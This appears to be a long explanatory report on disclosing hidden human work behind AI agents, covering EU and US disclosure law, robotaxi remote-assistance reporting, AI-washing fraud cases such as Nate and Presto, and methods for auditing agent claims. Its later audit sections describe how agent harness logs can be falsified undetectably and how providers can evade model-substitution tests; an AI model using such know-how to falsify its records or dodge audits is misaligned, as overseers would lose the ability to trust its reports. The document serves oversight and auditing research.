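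California's bot law prohibits using a bot online to mislead people about its artificial identity, but only if the person using it intends to deceive them in order to encourage a purchase or influence a vote. A clear disclosure avoids liability. The law may not cover a refund conversation, because the customer has already made the purchase.

The law defines a bot as an account for which all or substantially all actions are not the result of a person. A company that wants to avoid the notice therefore has a reason to emphasise its staff, because it could argue that an account is not a bot if staff approve many of its messages.

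### When a person does the machine's work

A provider must tell the customer that software is writing to her, but neither law requires it to tell her that a contractor is reading her complaint or deciding her refund.

One reason for this difference is that Article 50, as the Commission describes it, protects against impersonation, manipulation and fraud, which software can carry out on a scale that people cannot. Another is that companies have always employed people whom customers never meet, and few customers expect a notice about warehouse workers. A duty to disclose every human contribution would produce many useless notices.

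But the Commission also wants the notice to help people make informed decisions and judge how far to trust the system. An incomplete notice can make those decisions and judgments worse. A customer who reads "You are chatting with an AI" may conclude that no person will see her messages, and type something she would not tell a stranger. Meta's test of Muse led at least one employee to share information on that assumption. If the provider knows that contractors read some conversations, it could easily correct the impression by adding a sentence that says so.

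The GDPR partly fills this gap. An organisation that collects personal data must tell the people it concerns which recipients, or categories of recipients, will get it. If the agent's provider sends complaints to a company such as Duckbill, which sells human help to agent developers, that company is a recipient. The Court of Justice ruled in January 2023 that a person who asks is generally entitled to the recipients' actual names.

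However, a supplier's name reveals little about its work. "Duckbill" in a list of twenty suppliers could be a company that stores data or one whose workers read complaints. The retailer could also list only a category, such as "customer service suppliers", and the customer would have to ask again to get names. The retailer's own clerk would not be listed, because the Court held in June 2023 that employees who handle data under their employer's authority are not recipients. The GDPR can therefore help a determined customer discover that another company received her complaint, but it does not require the retailer to tell her at the moment a person takes over.

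Consumer law may require more if the hidden work makes an advertisement misleading. The European Commission says in its guidelines that the use of AI can be a main characteristic of a service, and that sellers must disclose main characteristics before the customer signs a contract.

### Laws that reward human involvement

A company that markets an agent usually has a reason to understate how much of the work people do, but laws on automated decisions give it a reason to overstate it.

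Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects. A company may make such decisions only on certain grounds, such as explicit consent, and it usually has to let people contest them and obtain human intervention. It must also provide meaningful information about the logic involved. Refusing a $60 refund is probably not significant enough for Article 22 to apply, but refusing credit can be.

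Article 22 does not apply if a person genuinely makes the decision. Guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018 require the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision and to consider all the relevant data. Under these guidelines, the retailer could not have a clerk simply confirm each of the instalment agent's recommendations and declare that a person makes every decision. In December 2023, the Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender draws heavily on the score.

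California's rules, which the state's privacy agency completed in 2025, contain a more detailed test. They cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare, although a separate federal law governs some financial data. A person's involvement takes a decision outside the rules only if the person:

- knows how to interpret the technology's output,
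- reviews and analyses the output and any other relevant information, and
- has the authority to make or change the decision.

From 1 January 2027, businesses that fail this test must notify consumers before using the technology, explain on request how it works and, with some exceptions, let them opt out.

Suppose one clerk approves or rejects 400 instalment applications in an eight-hour day and changes the agent's recommendation on two of them. The clerk has an average of 72 seconds for each application, including the bank statements. The retailer could advertise "instant AI credit decisions" on its website while its lawyers tell a regulator that a person decides every case, and both descriptions would have some basis in fact.

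A single automation rate cannot resolve the conflict. By a strict count, the rate is 0% because a person approved every application, yet the agent's recommendation determined the result in 398 of 400 cases. The clerk may have agreed with all 398 after careful thought, but 72 seconds makes that doubtful. A regulator would need to know how long the clerk spent on each case, what the clerk could see and how often the clerk caught deliberately wrong recommendations.

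The incentive does some good, because it also encourages companies to hire competent reviewers and give them time. But a reviewer who just clicks "approve" costs less, and an outsider may not be able to tell the difference. The AI Act weakens the incentive somewhat, because its duty to tell people about a high-risk system also covers systems that only assist with a decision. The instalment agent's customers should therefore receive that notice from December 2027 even if the clerk's review is genuine.

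### Laws on the largest models

California's SB 53 is one of two US state laws that focus on catastrophic risk. It applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. When they release a new frontier model or substantially modify an existing one, they must publish a report that covers its intended uses and restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. Catastrophic risks include a single incident that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

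The refund agent's provider has none of these duties because it does not train models. Even for a frontier developer, the law covers the harness only indirectly. A safety framework may describe filters and monitoring around the model, and some serious incidents that a developer must report could begin in the harness. But the law does not separately require developers to document tools, retry rules or human fallbacks.

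SB 53 probably did not require the appendix in which OpenAI reported how its dots behave. The law's reporting requirement applies to new or substantially modified models, and a new harness around an existing model is not obviously either. Dots run on GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI had published that model's system card almost four weeks before it launched them.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments brought it closer to the Californian law, and it too focuses on frontier models and their developers. It sets a shorter deadline for reporting safety incidents, 72 hours instead of California's usual 15 days, but creates no general duty to document an agent product.

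### What robotaxi companies report about human help

Regulators have more experience with hidden human work in robotaxis, which drive without anyone at the wheel but can get help from people elsewhere. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' rules, *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, distinguish remote drivers from remote assistants. A remote driver steers, brakes or accelerates the car in real time. A remote assistant gives live guidance in the form of information, advice or a new goal when the car meets a situation it cannot manage, and the car continues to drive itself.

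The DMV completed a major revision of its rules on 28 April 2026. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) notes that robotaxis must still meet separate requirements from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates passenger services.

Until this revision, companies that tested self-driving cars in California had to report disengagements, or times when autonomous mode was switched off. The California DMV explains in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that it dropped this requirement because the reports included routine and precautionary interventions and "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies with a test driver in the car now report each month only cases where the driver took over because a malfunction or degraded performance kept the system from driving reliably.

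The old count would not have measured remote assistance well either, because a car can stay in autonomous mode while it receives advice. Still, it was a public measure of how often people intervened, and its replacement covers fewer interventions.

The DMV now requires driverless car companies to file a monthly report on immobilisations, in which a car stops and needs help to move. The report must include how long the car stood still, whether remote assistance tried to move it, and who or what eventually moved it. Companies applying for a driverless permit must also describe their remote operations in a safety case, a structured argument that the car is safe enough. The table compares these duties with the figures that an agent provider should disclose about its staff.

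| Figure | Closest requirement in the DMV's rules |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The safety case describes what starts remote assistance |
| Waiting time | The safety case covers response times and average and maximum communication delays |
| Data seen by staff | The safety case lists the data shared, such as camera feeds and speed |
| Staff capacity | A published plan for police and firefighters gives the hours of remote support, but the safety case has no entry for the number of cars per assistant |
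| Hand-off rate | Monthly reports cover remote help for immobilised cars, not other requests |
| Failure rate without staff | None |

Suppose a company's cars make 1,000 trips and request advice 150 times. Assistants answer 147 requests in time, and three cars block a lane until someone moves them. The monthly report will include the three immobilisations but not the other 147 requests, although some of those cars might also have been stuck if nobody had answered.

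The information goes first to the regulator, and companies may redact trade secrets from the version that the public can request. Companies must tell passengers what personal information they collect about them, but that notice need not mention whether an assistant is helping the car. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* prohibits manufacturers from advertising a car for sale or lease as autonomous unless it meets the legal definition. That definition depends on whether the car can drive without a person's active control or monitoring, so a car that often requests advice can still qualify.

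Before a November 2024 decision, CPUC programmes did not require detailed information about stoppages without a collision. Highways News' *California strengthens driverless reporting detail requirements* reports that companies must now describe individual incidents, including stoppages and traffic citations.

Companies have resisted publishing some of these data. Waymo, which runs robotaxis in several US cities, wrote in a filing with the regulator that it had claimed confidentiality over stoppage data in January 2026 and then decided to release the data voluntarily. It kept its confidentiality claim for the quarterly reports. In the filing, Waymo also discusses whether a car needed the help it received during a stop in order to continue. Because cars may not have needed all the help they received, a log of requests for help gives only an upper limit on how many trips depended on people,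 as with the refund agent's hand-offs.

Federal rules add little about human help. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires reports of certain crashes involving automated driving systems under an order it last revised in June 2025. California has written those requirements into its own rules, so they would continue there if NHTSA withdrew the order. The reports can show what happened on trips that ended in a crash, but they don't cover trips on which human advice prevented one.

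In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how often remote assistants intervened. All seven refused to say, according to his office's report *Remote Back Seat Operators*, but they gave more detail on other questions. Half of Waymo's assistants worked overseas, where they needed a local driving licence but not a US one. Average one-way communication delays ranged from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds. Tesla said its staff could also drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles an hour.

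Most companies stressed that assistants only advise, and all seven said their cars would ignore dangerous advice. But federal crash investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after relying on incorrect information from an assistant. This shows that advice can change what a car does, although one case is not enough to tell how often that happens.

Markey's office treats how often a car gets help as evidence of its true level of autonomy. The DMV's criticism of disengagement reports suggests a counterargument, since a cautious company may request advice more often and have a safer service. Ranking companies by requests per mile could push them to let cars guess instead of requesting advice. This is a good reason not to use the number alone as a safety score, but a weaker reason to keep it secret, because a city or an investor may want to know how many more assistants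 a larger fleet would need.

Tesla (2026) told the CPUC that Waymo's cars stopped in traffic lanes and intersections during a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, and that Waymo designs them to request confirmation from remote assistants in blackouts. Tesla competes with Waymo and had an interest in the comparison with its own cars, which had drivers in that city. But cars designed to send more requests when traffic lights fail will send many at once, so the average rate on ordinary days would not show whether a company has enough assistants for a blackout.

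California's new rules require companies to certify that remote staff will answer emergency officials within 30 seconds. During the drafting, San Francisco's transport agency, the SFMTA, asked the DMV to collect monthly figures for calls answered within 30 seconds, one minute and two minutes, to show whether companies meet this standard. The final testing rules require monthly reports on system failures, immobilisations, miles driven and hard braking, but not on these response times.

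Lawmakers have proposed going further. A California bill would set requirements for remote assistants, emergency response and data management (California Senate Committee on Transportation, *SB 1246*, 2026). In Congress, Markey announced plans for a bill that would set standards for assistants' location, qualifications and communication delays, and require companies to report on remote assistance.

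## Fraud and consumer law on exaggerated automation

A company that has no duty to report its human helpers can still break the law by lying about them. Since 2024, US authorities have brought several cases over exaggerated AI claims, known as "AI washing", using laws much older than language models. *The First Real Test* (2026), a note on these cases by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, traces the term to "greenwashing", which means exaggerating a product's environmental benefits.

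### What the authorities have to prove

Suppose the refund agent's provider tells the kitchen goods retailer that the agent completes 97% of refunds without staff, when the true figure is 82%. An authority that wants to act on this has to show that:

1. the provider made a claim, for example in an advertisement, a sales pitch or a demonstration,
2. the claim was false, or left out a fact that made it misleading, and
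3. the truth would have mattered to a reasonable buyer or investor, a test that lawyers call materiality.

The main US laws differ in what else they require.

| Law | Who can bring a case | State of mind | Reliance or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securities Act, Section 17(a)(2) | Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Carelessness is enough | Not required |
| Exchange Act, Section 10(b) | SEC, investors, or prosecutors in criminal cases | Knowledge or recklessness; prosecutors must prove wilfulness | Required only when investors sue |
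| Wire fraud statute | Federal prosecutors | Intent to defraud | Not required |
| FTC Act, Section 5 | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | No fault required | Not required, but the claim must be likely to mislead reasonable consumers |

A duty to document applies before anyone complains, and to honest companies too. Fraud law, by contrast, usually requires a statement. Section 17(a)(2), for instance, covers an omission only if the missing fact makes something the company did say misleading. A provider that never mentions staff or automation may therefore have broken no fraud law, even if the retailer wrongly assumes that software does everything.

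### Nate's automation rate

Albert Saniger founded Nate in 2018 to sell a shopping app. When a user found an item online and pressed "buy", the app would supposedly choose the size, enter the billing and delivery details and confirm the order. In April 2025, federal prosecutors in New York charged Saniger with securities fraud and wire fraud. They allege in their press release, *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, that he raised more than $40 million after telling investors that AI made these purchases "without human intervention". They say the automation rate was actually "effectively zero percent", and that hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre completed the purchases by hand. Saniger allegedly told employees to keep the rate secret, restricted access to the dashboard that displayed it, and called the data a trade secret.

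The SEC's *Complaint* (2025), filed in a parallel civil case, says an investor's employee asked how often a person had to get involved. In February 2020, Saniger allegedly replied that the success rate was 93% to 97%, counting "the automation piece only" and ignoring problems such as declined cards. For the sites that mattered most to Nate's customers, he allegedly put it above 99%. According to the SEC, people were completing virtually all orders at the time. The investor paid $4 million for shares about five weeks later.

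The qualifications in that reply show how an accurate rate can still mislead. Software might complete 95% of test purchases while contractors handle every real order. A defence lawyer could argue that Saniger meant something like this. The SEC treats the figure as an answer to the question he was asked, which was about people.

The same employee had also made a successful purchase through the app. The SEC alleges that Saniger kept engineers on standby during demonstrations and gave them a "VIP" list of potential investors, so that workers could complete those people's orders quickly. A buyer who sends the refund agent a few trial requests could be fooled in the same way.

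In autumn 2021, Nate began using bots, simple programs that could handle only particular websites, and a significant share of orders then went through without manual work. Even so, the SEC distinguishes these bots in its complaint from the AI that Saniger had described to investors. The refund agent's provider would face a similar problem if it advertised that "AI completes 82% of refunds", because coded rules complete 200 of those 820 refunds without the model.

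Saniger pleaded not guilty in December 2025 (MLex, *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges over AI claims*, 2025). In June 2026, Quinn Emanuel described his case as the first AI disclosure case to head towards trial instead of a settlement. The court had set a September deadline for pretrial motions and a status conference for 5 November, so a verdict before 2027 is unlikely. Until there is a verdict, the account of what happened at Nate remains an allegation.

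### Presto's drive-through orders

Presto Automation sold restaurants Presto Voice, which took drive-through orders. *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), an SEC order of 14 January, sets out the agency's findings against the company. These findings are firmer than the allegations against Saniger because Presto accepted the order, but it did so without admitting or denying them, and no court has tested them.

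Between October 2022 and May 2023, Presto claimed in five registration statements, the documents a company files before selling securities, that Presto Voice eliminated human order taking. The first version of its own technology worked like this:

1. A driver spoke, and speech recognition turned the words into text.
2. A worker in a country such as the Philippines or India read the text and entered the order.
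3. The software converted the confirmation to audio and played it to the driver.

A person had to enter every order. In June 2023, Presto began testing a more advanced version at a few restaurants, where people entered about 70% of orders.

Presto also told investors that its "non-intervention" rate was above 95%. The rate counted only interventions by restaurant staff and left out those by Presto's own workers abroad. The refund agent's provider could inflate its rate the same way. Of the retailer's 1,000 weekly requests, software completes 820, people complete 150 and the other 30 fail. Suppose the provider's contractors handle 100 of those 150 and the retailer's clerk handles 50. If the provider counts only the clerk's work as human intervention, it can add the contractors' 100 to the 820 and report a rate of 92%, although the automation rate is 82%.

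Some of Presto's executives saw the problem, and one wrote in January 2023 that the company was advertising its AI's accuracy to investors "without disclosing AI is doing NONE of the work". In August 2023, according to Gizmodo's *The Secret Behind AI Drive-Thrus*, Presto still said that its product took over 95% of orders "without any human intervention".

The SEC also objected to Presto describing the technology as its own. Until September 2022, every Presto Voice unit in commercial use ran on technology from another company, Hi Auto. Bankers who read an incomplete disclosure later asked whether Presto could keep serving its largest customer if the supplier left. A retailer whose refund agent depends on another company's model has reason to ask the same question.

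The SEC ordered Presto to stop violating the law but imposed no fine, after considering the company's finances and cooperation. It based the main charge on Section 17(a)(2), so it did not have to show that anyone intended to deceive. It also found that nobody at Presto was formally responsible for the accuracy of its filings. Public companies must maintain procedures for checking what they disclose, one of the few duties in this area that apply before anyone makes a false claim.

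### The 700 engineers of Builder.ai

Outsiders who don't know how a company divides work between people and software can also overestimate the human share. Builder.ai, a Microsoft-backed London company, sold custom apps and promoted an AI called Natasha. Startuppedia reported that when the company collapsed in 2025, a post on X claimed that about 700 engineers in India had hand-written the code Builder.ai presented as AI output. Many outlets repeated the number. Mousicos (2025), in *AI Chatbot Turns Out to Be 700 Engineers in India*, wrote that the engineers had reportedly posed as Natasha.

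The Pragmatic Engineer's *Builder.ai did not "fake AI with 700 engineers"* rejects this story, based on interviews with former employees. About 15 engineers had built a working code generator that used GPT and Claude models. Builder.ai also used 500 to 1,000 developers from outsourcing companies in several countries to build apps for its customers, and the figure of 700 probably refers to them. The company had not hidden these developers entirely, since it told customers in 2021 that Natasha worked with a "network of geeks". Faking a code generator with people would also have made little sense in 2024, when a language model could produce code much faster. Orosz (2025), who writes the newsletter, had repeated the false story a week earlier and published a correction in *The Pulse #137*.

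Despite the correction, the company may still have exaggerated its automation, because the engineers knew how the code generator worked but not necessarily what executives told investors. The Next Web (2019) relayed a Wall Street Journal investigation in which former employees suggested that the company, then called Engineer.ai, used no AI to build apps. TechSpot quoted the line "human labor isn't part of the story" from a 2022 internal memo. If the memo is genuine, executives wanted investors to hear less about the developers. The accusation about the company's finances is better documented. The Pragmatic Engineer cites a Financial Times report that Builder.ai had cut its estimate of 2024 revenue from $220 million to about $55 million.

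Both the code generator and the large workforce were real. Outsiders did not know how much of a typical app each produced, so they guessed. As a result, the engineers who had built the software feared for their careers.

### Automation in the FTC's cases

The FTC acts against deceptive claims to consumers and small businesses. Among its AI cases of 2025 and 2026, the Growth Cave case comes closest to a dispute about how much a product automates. The company claimed that its GrowthBox software would "automate nearly 100% of the process" of setting up and running an online course. According to the complaint, as quoted by the law firm DLA Piper (2026), users themselves had to upload their advertisements, set appointments and enter messages to customers.

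Automation was a side issue in the case, however. The FTC mainly accused Growth Cave of using false promises of income to take about $50 million from consumers. It announced settlements with all defendants in January 2026. The settlements do not establish how much of a process software must complete before a company may advertise it as "nearly 100%" automated.

Other FTC cases that commentators group under AI washing concern different claims:

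- **Accuracy:** Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. The FTC alleged that the tool performed poorly on anything other than academic writing, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit.
- **Earnings and refunds:** Air AI promised entrepreneurs substantial earnings and a refund guarantee. The FTC also challenged claims about its product's performance, but these were a smaller part of the case.
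- **Quality:** DoNotPay advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC objected in 2024 that the service could not replace a human lawyer's expertise.
- **Existence:** Cox Media Group's parent company and two other firms offered advertisers a tool that listened to conversations through smart devices. The FTC alleged in 2026 that the technology did not exist, according to Tech Jacks Solutions.

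Accuracy and automation are easy to confuse, because human workers can raise a product's accuracy. A Presto executive wrote in 2022 that accuracy could reach 95% or more with humans involved. A restaurant could therefore test Presto Voice, find that nearly every order was right, and still not know how many orders the software had taken without human help.

### Which statements were specific enough to be false

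| Statement | Fact that could disprove it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Nate buys "without human intervention" | Contractors completed the purchases | Alleged |
| Nate's success rate is 93% to 97% | People handled virtually all orders | Alleged |
| Presto Voice eliminates human order taking | A worker entered every order | SEC finding, neither admitted nor denied |
| Presto Voice's "non-intervention" rate is above 95% | The rate left out Presto's own workers | SEC finding, neither admitted nor denied |
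| GrowthBox automates "nearly 100% of the process" | Users did several steps themselves | Alleged, then settled |

Each of these statements gives a quantity or rules out human work, so a record of who did what can disprove it. The label "AI-powered" does neither, and because Presto Voice used AI to recognise speech, the label would have been true even at restaurants where a worker entered every order.

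The label can still be false if no working AI is involved. The SEC alleges that Nate had no working AI model for making purchases, so it counts Saniger's claim that AI powered the app among his alleged misstatements. A vague label can also mislead when combined with something else, such as a staged demonstration. But if a model does at least some of the work, a case based on the label alone would be hard to win. Courts usually treat loose praise such as "revolutionary" as puffery, which is sales talk that no reasonable buyer would take as fact.

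The legal risk of making specific claims gives companies a reason to say less. Quinn Emanuel soundly advises them to take particular care with concrete, verifiable metrics, but the easiest way to follow that advice is to publish none. A provider that reports an automation rate of 82% takes a legal risk if it has miscounted, while a competitor that advertises "AI-powered refunds" takes almost none. A retailer learns more from the first provider, but that provider gets no legal benefit from being more open.

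A precise claim is safer if the company also defines what it is counting. Where Presto's rate did reach 95%, the company could have written that restaurant staff did not intervene in 95% of orders and that its own workers entered all of them. Investors would then have understood the product, though they would have found it less impressive.

### Whether existing fraud law is enough

The case for relying on fraud law is that it already applies to any technology. Quinn Emanuel compares the AI cases with the SEC's action against Theranos, a blood-testing company that ran most samples on modified commercial machines while promoting its own device. The SEC did not need a law specific to blood tests to bring that action. Fraud law also has no list of agents or components that could go out of date, and it puts little burden on honest providers, whereas a documentation duty makes every provider fill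 in forms because a few lie.

An investigation can also lead to disclosure. After Presto learned that the SEC was investigating it, the company revealed in October 2023 that it used human agents. In November it said they were involved in over 70% of orders, and in December it said the figure was 100% at most locations. The SEC issued its order more than a year later.

But investors had already bought Presto's shares, and the company raised about $55.5 million in September 2022 and $9.5 million in May 2023 while the misleading statements were in circulation. Nate's case has moved even more slowly. Saniger allegedly began misleading investors in spring 2019, and a June 2022 news article questioned the company's use of AI. Nate closed in January 2023, but the indictment came only in April 2025 (Fortune, 2025), after investors had lost tens of millions of dollars.

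Cases brought late often recover little money. Air AI's settlement included a judgment of $18 million, but its operators will pay only $50,000 because they cannot afford the rest, according to CFO Dive. The court also partly suspended judgments of about $48.6 million in the Growth Cave case, Everything-PR reported.

The cases against Nate and Presto also protect investors, not users. Nate's users mostly got what they ordered, so they may have lost no money, but the contractors who completed purchases by hand presumably saw delivery addresses and perhaps payment details that users thought they were giving to software. The SEC's complaint seeks penalties, the return of Saniger's profits and a ban on his running a public company, but nothing for those users. The FTC can act for users directly, as it did in Growth Cave, but its recent AI cases have mostly concerned money that consumers lost.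 A customer who gets her $60 back for the kettle and never learns that a contractor read her complaint has no financial loss to report.

Fraud law therefore deters specific lies better than it informs buyers. A duty to disclose would cover providers that now say nothing, which probably outnumber those that lie. A founder willing to deceive investors could still fill in the form dishonestly, but a false hand-off rate in a dated document is a specific statement that an investigator could check against the provider's records.

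## Checking disclosures and protecting secrets

An investigator can check a disclosed hand-off rate only if the provider states exactly what the rate covers. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) argues that a claim can be checked only if it specifies four things in advance: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records that would settle the claim and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. "Our agent rarely needs people" specifies none of these, but the refund agent's provider could instead write that staff, including contractors, completed no more than 15% of the requests that version 4.2 received in the first week of November, and name the logs and shift records that would confirm it.

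An outsider can test such a statement in five ways, each of which requires more access than the one before.

| Method | What the tester needs | What it can prove | What can mislead the tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using the product | An account | That the product handles certain requests, and sometimes that another model answered | Artificial delays, or staff on standby for testers |
| Comparing documents | Public pages and contracts | That two statements conflict | Documents that agree but are all wrong |
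| Inspecting logs | The provider's records | What happened in a particular case | Missing or false entries |
| Rerunning tasks | A test copy of the version on sale | How often that version fails without staff | Different settings, hidden help, chance |
| Auditing staffing records | Rosters, staff accounts and invoices | How much human work the provider paid for | Shared accounts, or workers at another company |

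### Testing from the outside

A detailed answer that arrives two seconds after a long complaint almost certainly came from software. A ten-minute wait is much weaker evidence that a human clerk replied, because the request may have been queued on a busy server. Developers also slow chatbots down on purpose. *Beyond Words* (2025), a paper on human-like typing in chatbots, cites studies in which people found a chatbot more human when it delayed its replies. According to *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025), users prefer a short delay to none. Wording is no more reliable, since clerks can paste standard replies and developers can program chatbots to make typing mistakes.

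Testers can learn more from a pattern over many requests than from a single request. If $90 refunds arrive at any hour but $110 refunds arrive only on weekdays, there is probably a limit between those amounts above which a person handles the refund. This pattern would not appear if the provider had contractors in several time zones. A provider could also recognise the tester and treat their requests differently, as Nate allegedly did when it prioritised orders from potential investors.

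Statistical tests can detect some undisclosed model switching. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, describes one that takes 200 requests and costs less than $0.16 in API charges. The tester runs the promised model on a separate computer and calculates how surprising each answer would be if that model had written it. Honest providers use different settings, which can make all the answers more or less surprising, so the test corrects for this overall shift before counting the answers that are still very surprising.

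The researchers simulated providers that sent 10% of requests to another model. In 13 of 16 setups, the test caught this at least 69% of the time, and it wrongly flagged each of 26 honest services in at most 6.9% of audits. But in one setup, where the substitute was an earlier release of the promised model, the test never caught the switch when it affected 10% of requests, and caught it only 7% of the time when it affected 25%.

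The method requires a copy of the promised model, so it doesn't work for closed models such as GPT or Claude. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a dishonest provider may also recognise unusual test questions and send only those to the promised model. A positive result does not prove deception. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) compared companies that offered the same model and found detectable differences in 14 of 15 pairs, which it attributes to the numerical precision and low-level code each company used. These tests would probably work less well through a refund agent's chat window, because the agent adds retrieved policies and scripted replies to the model's text.

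### Comparing documents and inspecting logs

Comparing a provider's documents takes little effort and can expose a contradiction. If the provider says on its sales page that no person reads the chats, but lists a supplier of human help in its privacy notice, the retailer can ask it to explain the discrepancy. Consistent documents are weaker evidence, because the same company wrote them all. Similarly, a settings file may show that refunds above $100 require a clerk's approval, but it can't show that a clerk approved any particular refund.

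The auditor needs logs for that, which the harness usually writes itself. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found none whose records an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote them. Some gaps in these records are accidental. When a model sent several tool calls at once, the coding harness SWE-agent rejected the reply and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. This and one similar fault affected 19 of 28 runs in one set, and the saved records still looked complete.

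Careful reading does not reliably reveal altered records. The researchers changed one entry in each of 115 records and asked language models and people whether anyone had altered them. One model flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals. Another flagged 85% of the altered records but also 42% of the originals. Three people read each record, and their majority vote caught 37% of the altered ones.

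A second record, written by something other than the harness, worked much better. Dai and colleagues logged the traffic between harness and model from outside, along with the programs the harness started and the files that changed. In a test with rules fixed in advance, comparing the two records exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. The test used only coding tasks of at most seven minutes, and the method depends on whoever runs the second log being honest. The model's developer can provide a further check if it keeps its own copies of the calls to the model. In this test, its copies of all 708 calls matched the outside log exactly.

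The refund agent already has a second record of this kind, because the payment service lists every refund. An auditor can compare that list with the log to find refunds missing from either. The comparison wouldn't show whether the model or a clerk decided on a refund, because the payment service receives the same $60 instruction in both cases.

Approvals need a separate record too. In an invented case that Zhao works through, a firm claims that a person approves every email with an attachment that its agent sends to outsiders. The agent's chat window logged a confirmation for one email, but the separate server that issues approvals had no record of an approval. If the server's log is complete, that single email disproves the claim. To support the claim, an auditor would have to match every such email to an approval. For another email, the firm had lost the server's log, so the right verdict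 was "undecidable" rather than a violation.

### What a clean sample of 60 tasks proves

A program can compare two lists in full, but an auditor may have to read a case to decide whether a person affected the result. Auditors therefore often have to work with a sample.

Suppose the provider of another agent claims that staff complete fewer than 5% of its tasks. An auditor picks 60 tasks at random and finds no staffed case. If the true rate were 5%, each task would have a 95% chance of being free of staff, and the chance that all 60 are would be

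0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046, or 4.6%.

A higher rate would make a clean sample even less likely. The result is good evidence that the rate is below 5%, but it does not show that the rate is zero.

| True share of staffed tasks | Chance that 60 random tasks include none | Sample size at which a clean result is less than 5% likely |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 55% | 299 |
| 5% | 4.6% | 59 |
| 10% | 0.2% | 29 |
| 15% | 0.006% | 19 |

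The calculation depends on a random sample and complete logs. Staff complete 15% of the retailer's refund requests, so a clean sample of 60 should almost never occur. But staff complete only 5% of damage claims, so if the provider gives the auditor a folder of damage claims, the chance of a clean sample rises to 4.6%, nearly 800 times as high. Incomplete logs have the same effect. If the log records only one in three staffed cases, a staffed share of 15% appears as 5%. If it records one in fifteen, the auditor has a better than even chance of finding no staffed cases.

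After the provider hands over its log, the auditor should choose case numbers from a list that the provider did not prepare for the audit. A single case involving staff disproves a claim that the agent works "without human intervention", but not a claim that staff are involved in "fewer than 5%" of cases. If 3 cases in a sample of 60 involved staff, the true rate could plausibly be from 1% to 14%, and the auditor would need a larger sample to test the 5% claim.

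### Rerunning tasks and auditing staffing records

An auditor can avoid relying on the log by rerunning past cases on a test copy, provided nobody helps the software during the test. Dai and colleagues ran agents in an isolated network whose only exit was through their logging software, and no other outside connection succeeded. An auditor could isolate the refund agent in the same way and allow connections only to the model developer and a test payment system. If the provider insists on routing requests through its own server, contractors could be answering them there.

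The auditor also needs a baseline to compare a rerun's score with. Zhao reran a test of rules that flag agents with more permissions than their tasks need. The rules scored 0.654 on a scale from 0 to 1 that counts both misses and false alarms, only slightly more than the 0.601 scored by flagging every agent. For refunds, the auditor could compare the agent with a trivial program that pays every claim under $75.

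In interviews for *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), four responsible AI practitioners who act on audits said that besides a list of failures, they needed to know what the audit had covered, how it had produced each finding, and whether a successful attack still worked after a fix. The sample is small, but the requests are practical, because a provider told only that "the agent paid a false claim" cannot confirm that it has repaired the fault.

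Staffing records are the most direct check on the hand-off rate. If contractors completed 100 refund cases at about ten minutes each, they worked roughly 17 hours. An invoice for 200 hours would give the auditor reason to ask about the other 183. Those hours may have an innocent explanation, such as training, waiting time or work on another product. The auditor would also compare shift times with the times of completed cases and interview some of the workers.

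These records can also mislead. A provider that buys help by the task may have no record of hours, and it can label workers who finish cases "quality reviewers". Shared accounts make it impossible to tell who acted. In Zhao's example, the agent's log contains three emails, but the mail system shows four from an account that people could also use. The fourth may have come from the agent or a person. Giving every worker and agent a separate account would prevent this.

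### What version numbers, hashes and signatures show

All of these checks depend on knowing which version the auditor examined. The provider chooses version identifiers such as "4.2" and writes the change log. Both help the retailer connect a sudden rise in wrongful refusals to an update, but the provider can edit a prompt without changing the version number.

A hash is harder to get around. If the provider publishes the hash of its system prompt, an auditor who later receives the prompt can recalculate the hash to confirm that the text is the same. A digital signature adds proof that the holder of a particular key issued the prompt. Neither shows that a description of the prompt is true. The provider could publish a correct, signed hash and describe the prompt as "instructions for treating customers fairly" when it contains an instruction to offer store credit before cash.

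Protecting a log also cannot show that its entries were true when written. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) ranks protection in four levels: none, a log that only allows additions, a log in which each entry is linked to the previous one by a hash, and a signed log. Dai and colleagues tested the third level by making a coding harness falsify 28 records as it wrote them. All 28 passed the hash check because nobody had changed them afterwards.

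An auditor may also want proof that a published rule ran on a particular request. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, built a system that provides this while the rest of the agent stays private:

1. The developer publishes the code of the safety check and loads it into a protected area of a cloud computer, which calculates the code's hash.
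2. The developer's private agent runs inside the same area, and all its messages pass through the check.
3. The computer signs a statement containing the code's hash and a hash of the request and answer.
4. The user compares these with the published code and the conversation.

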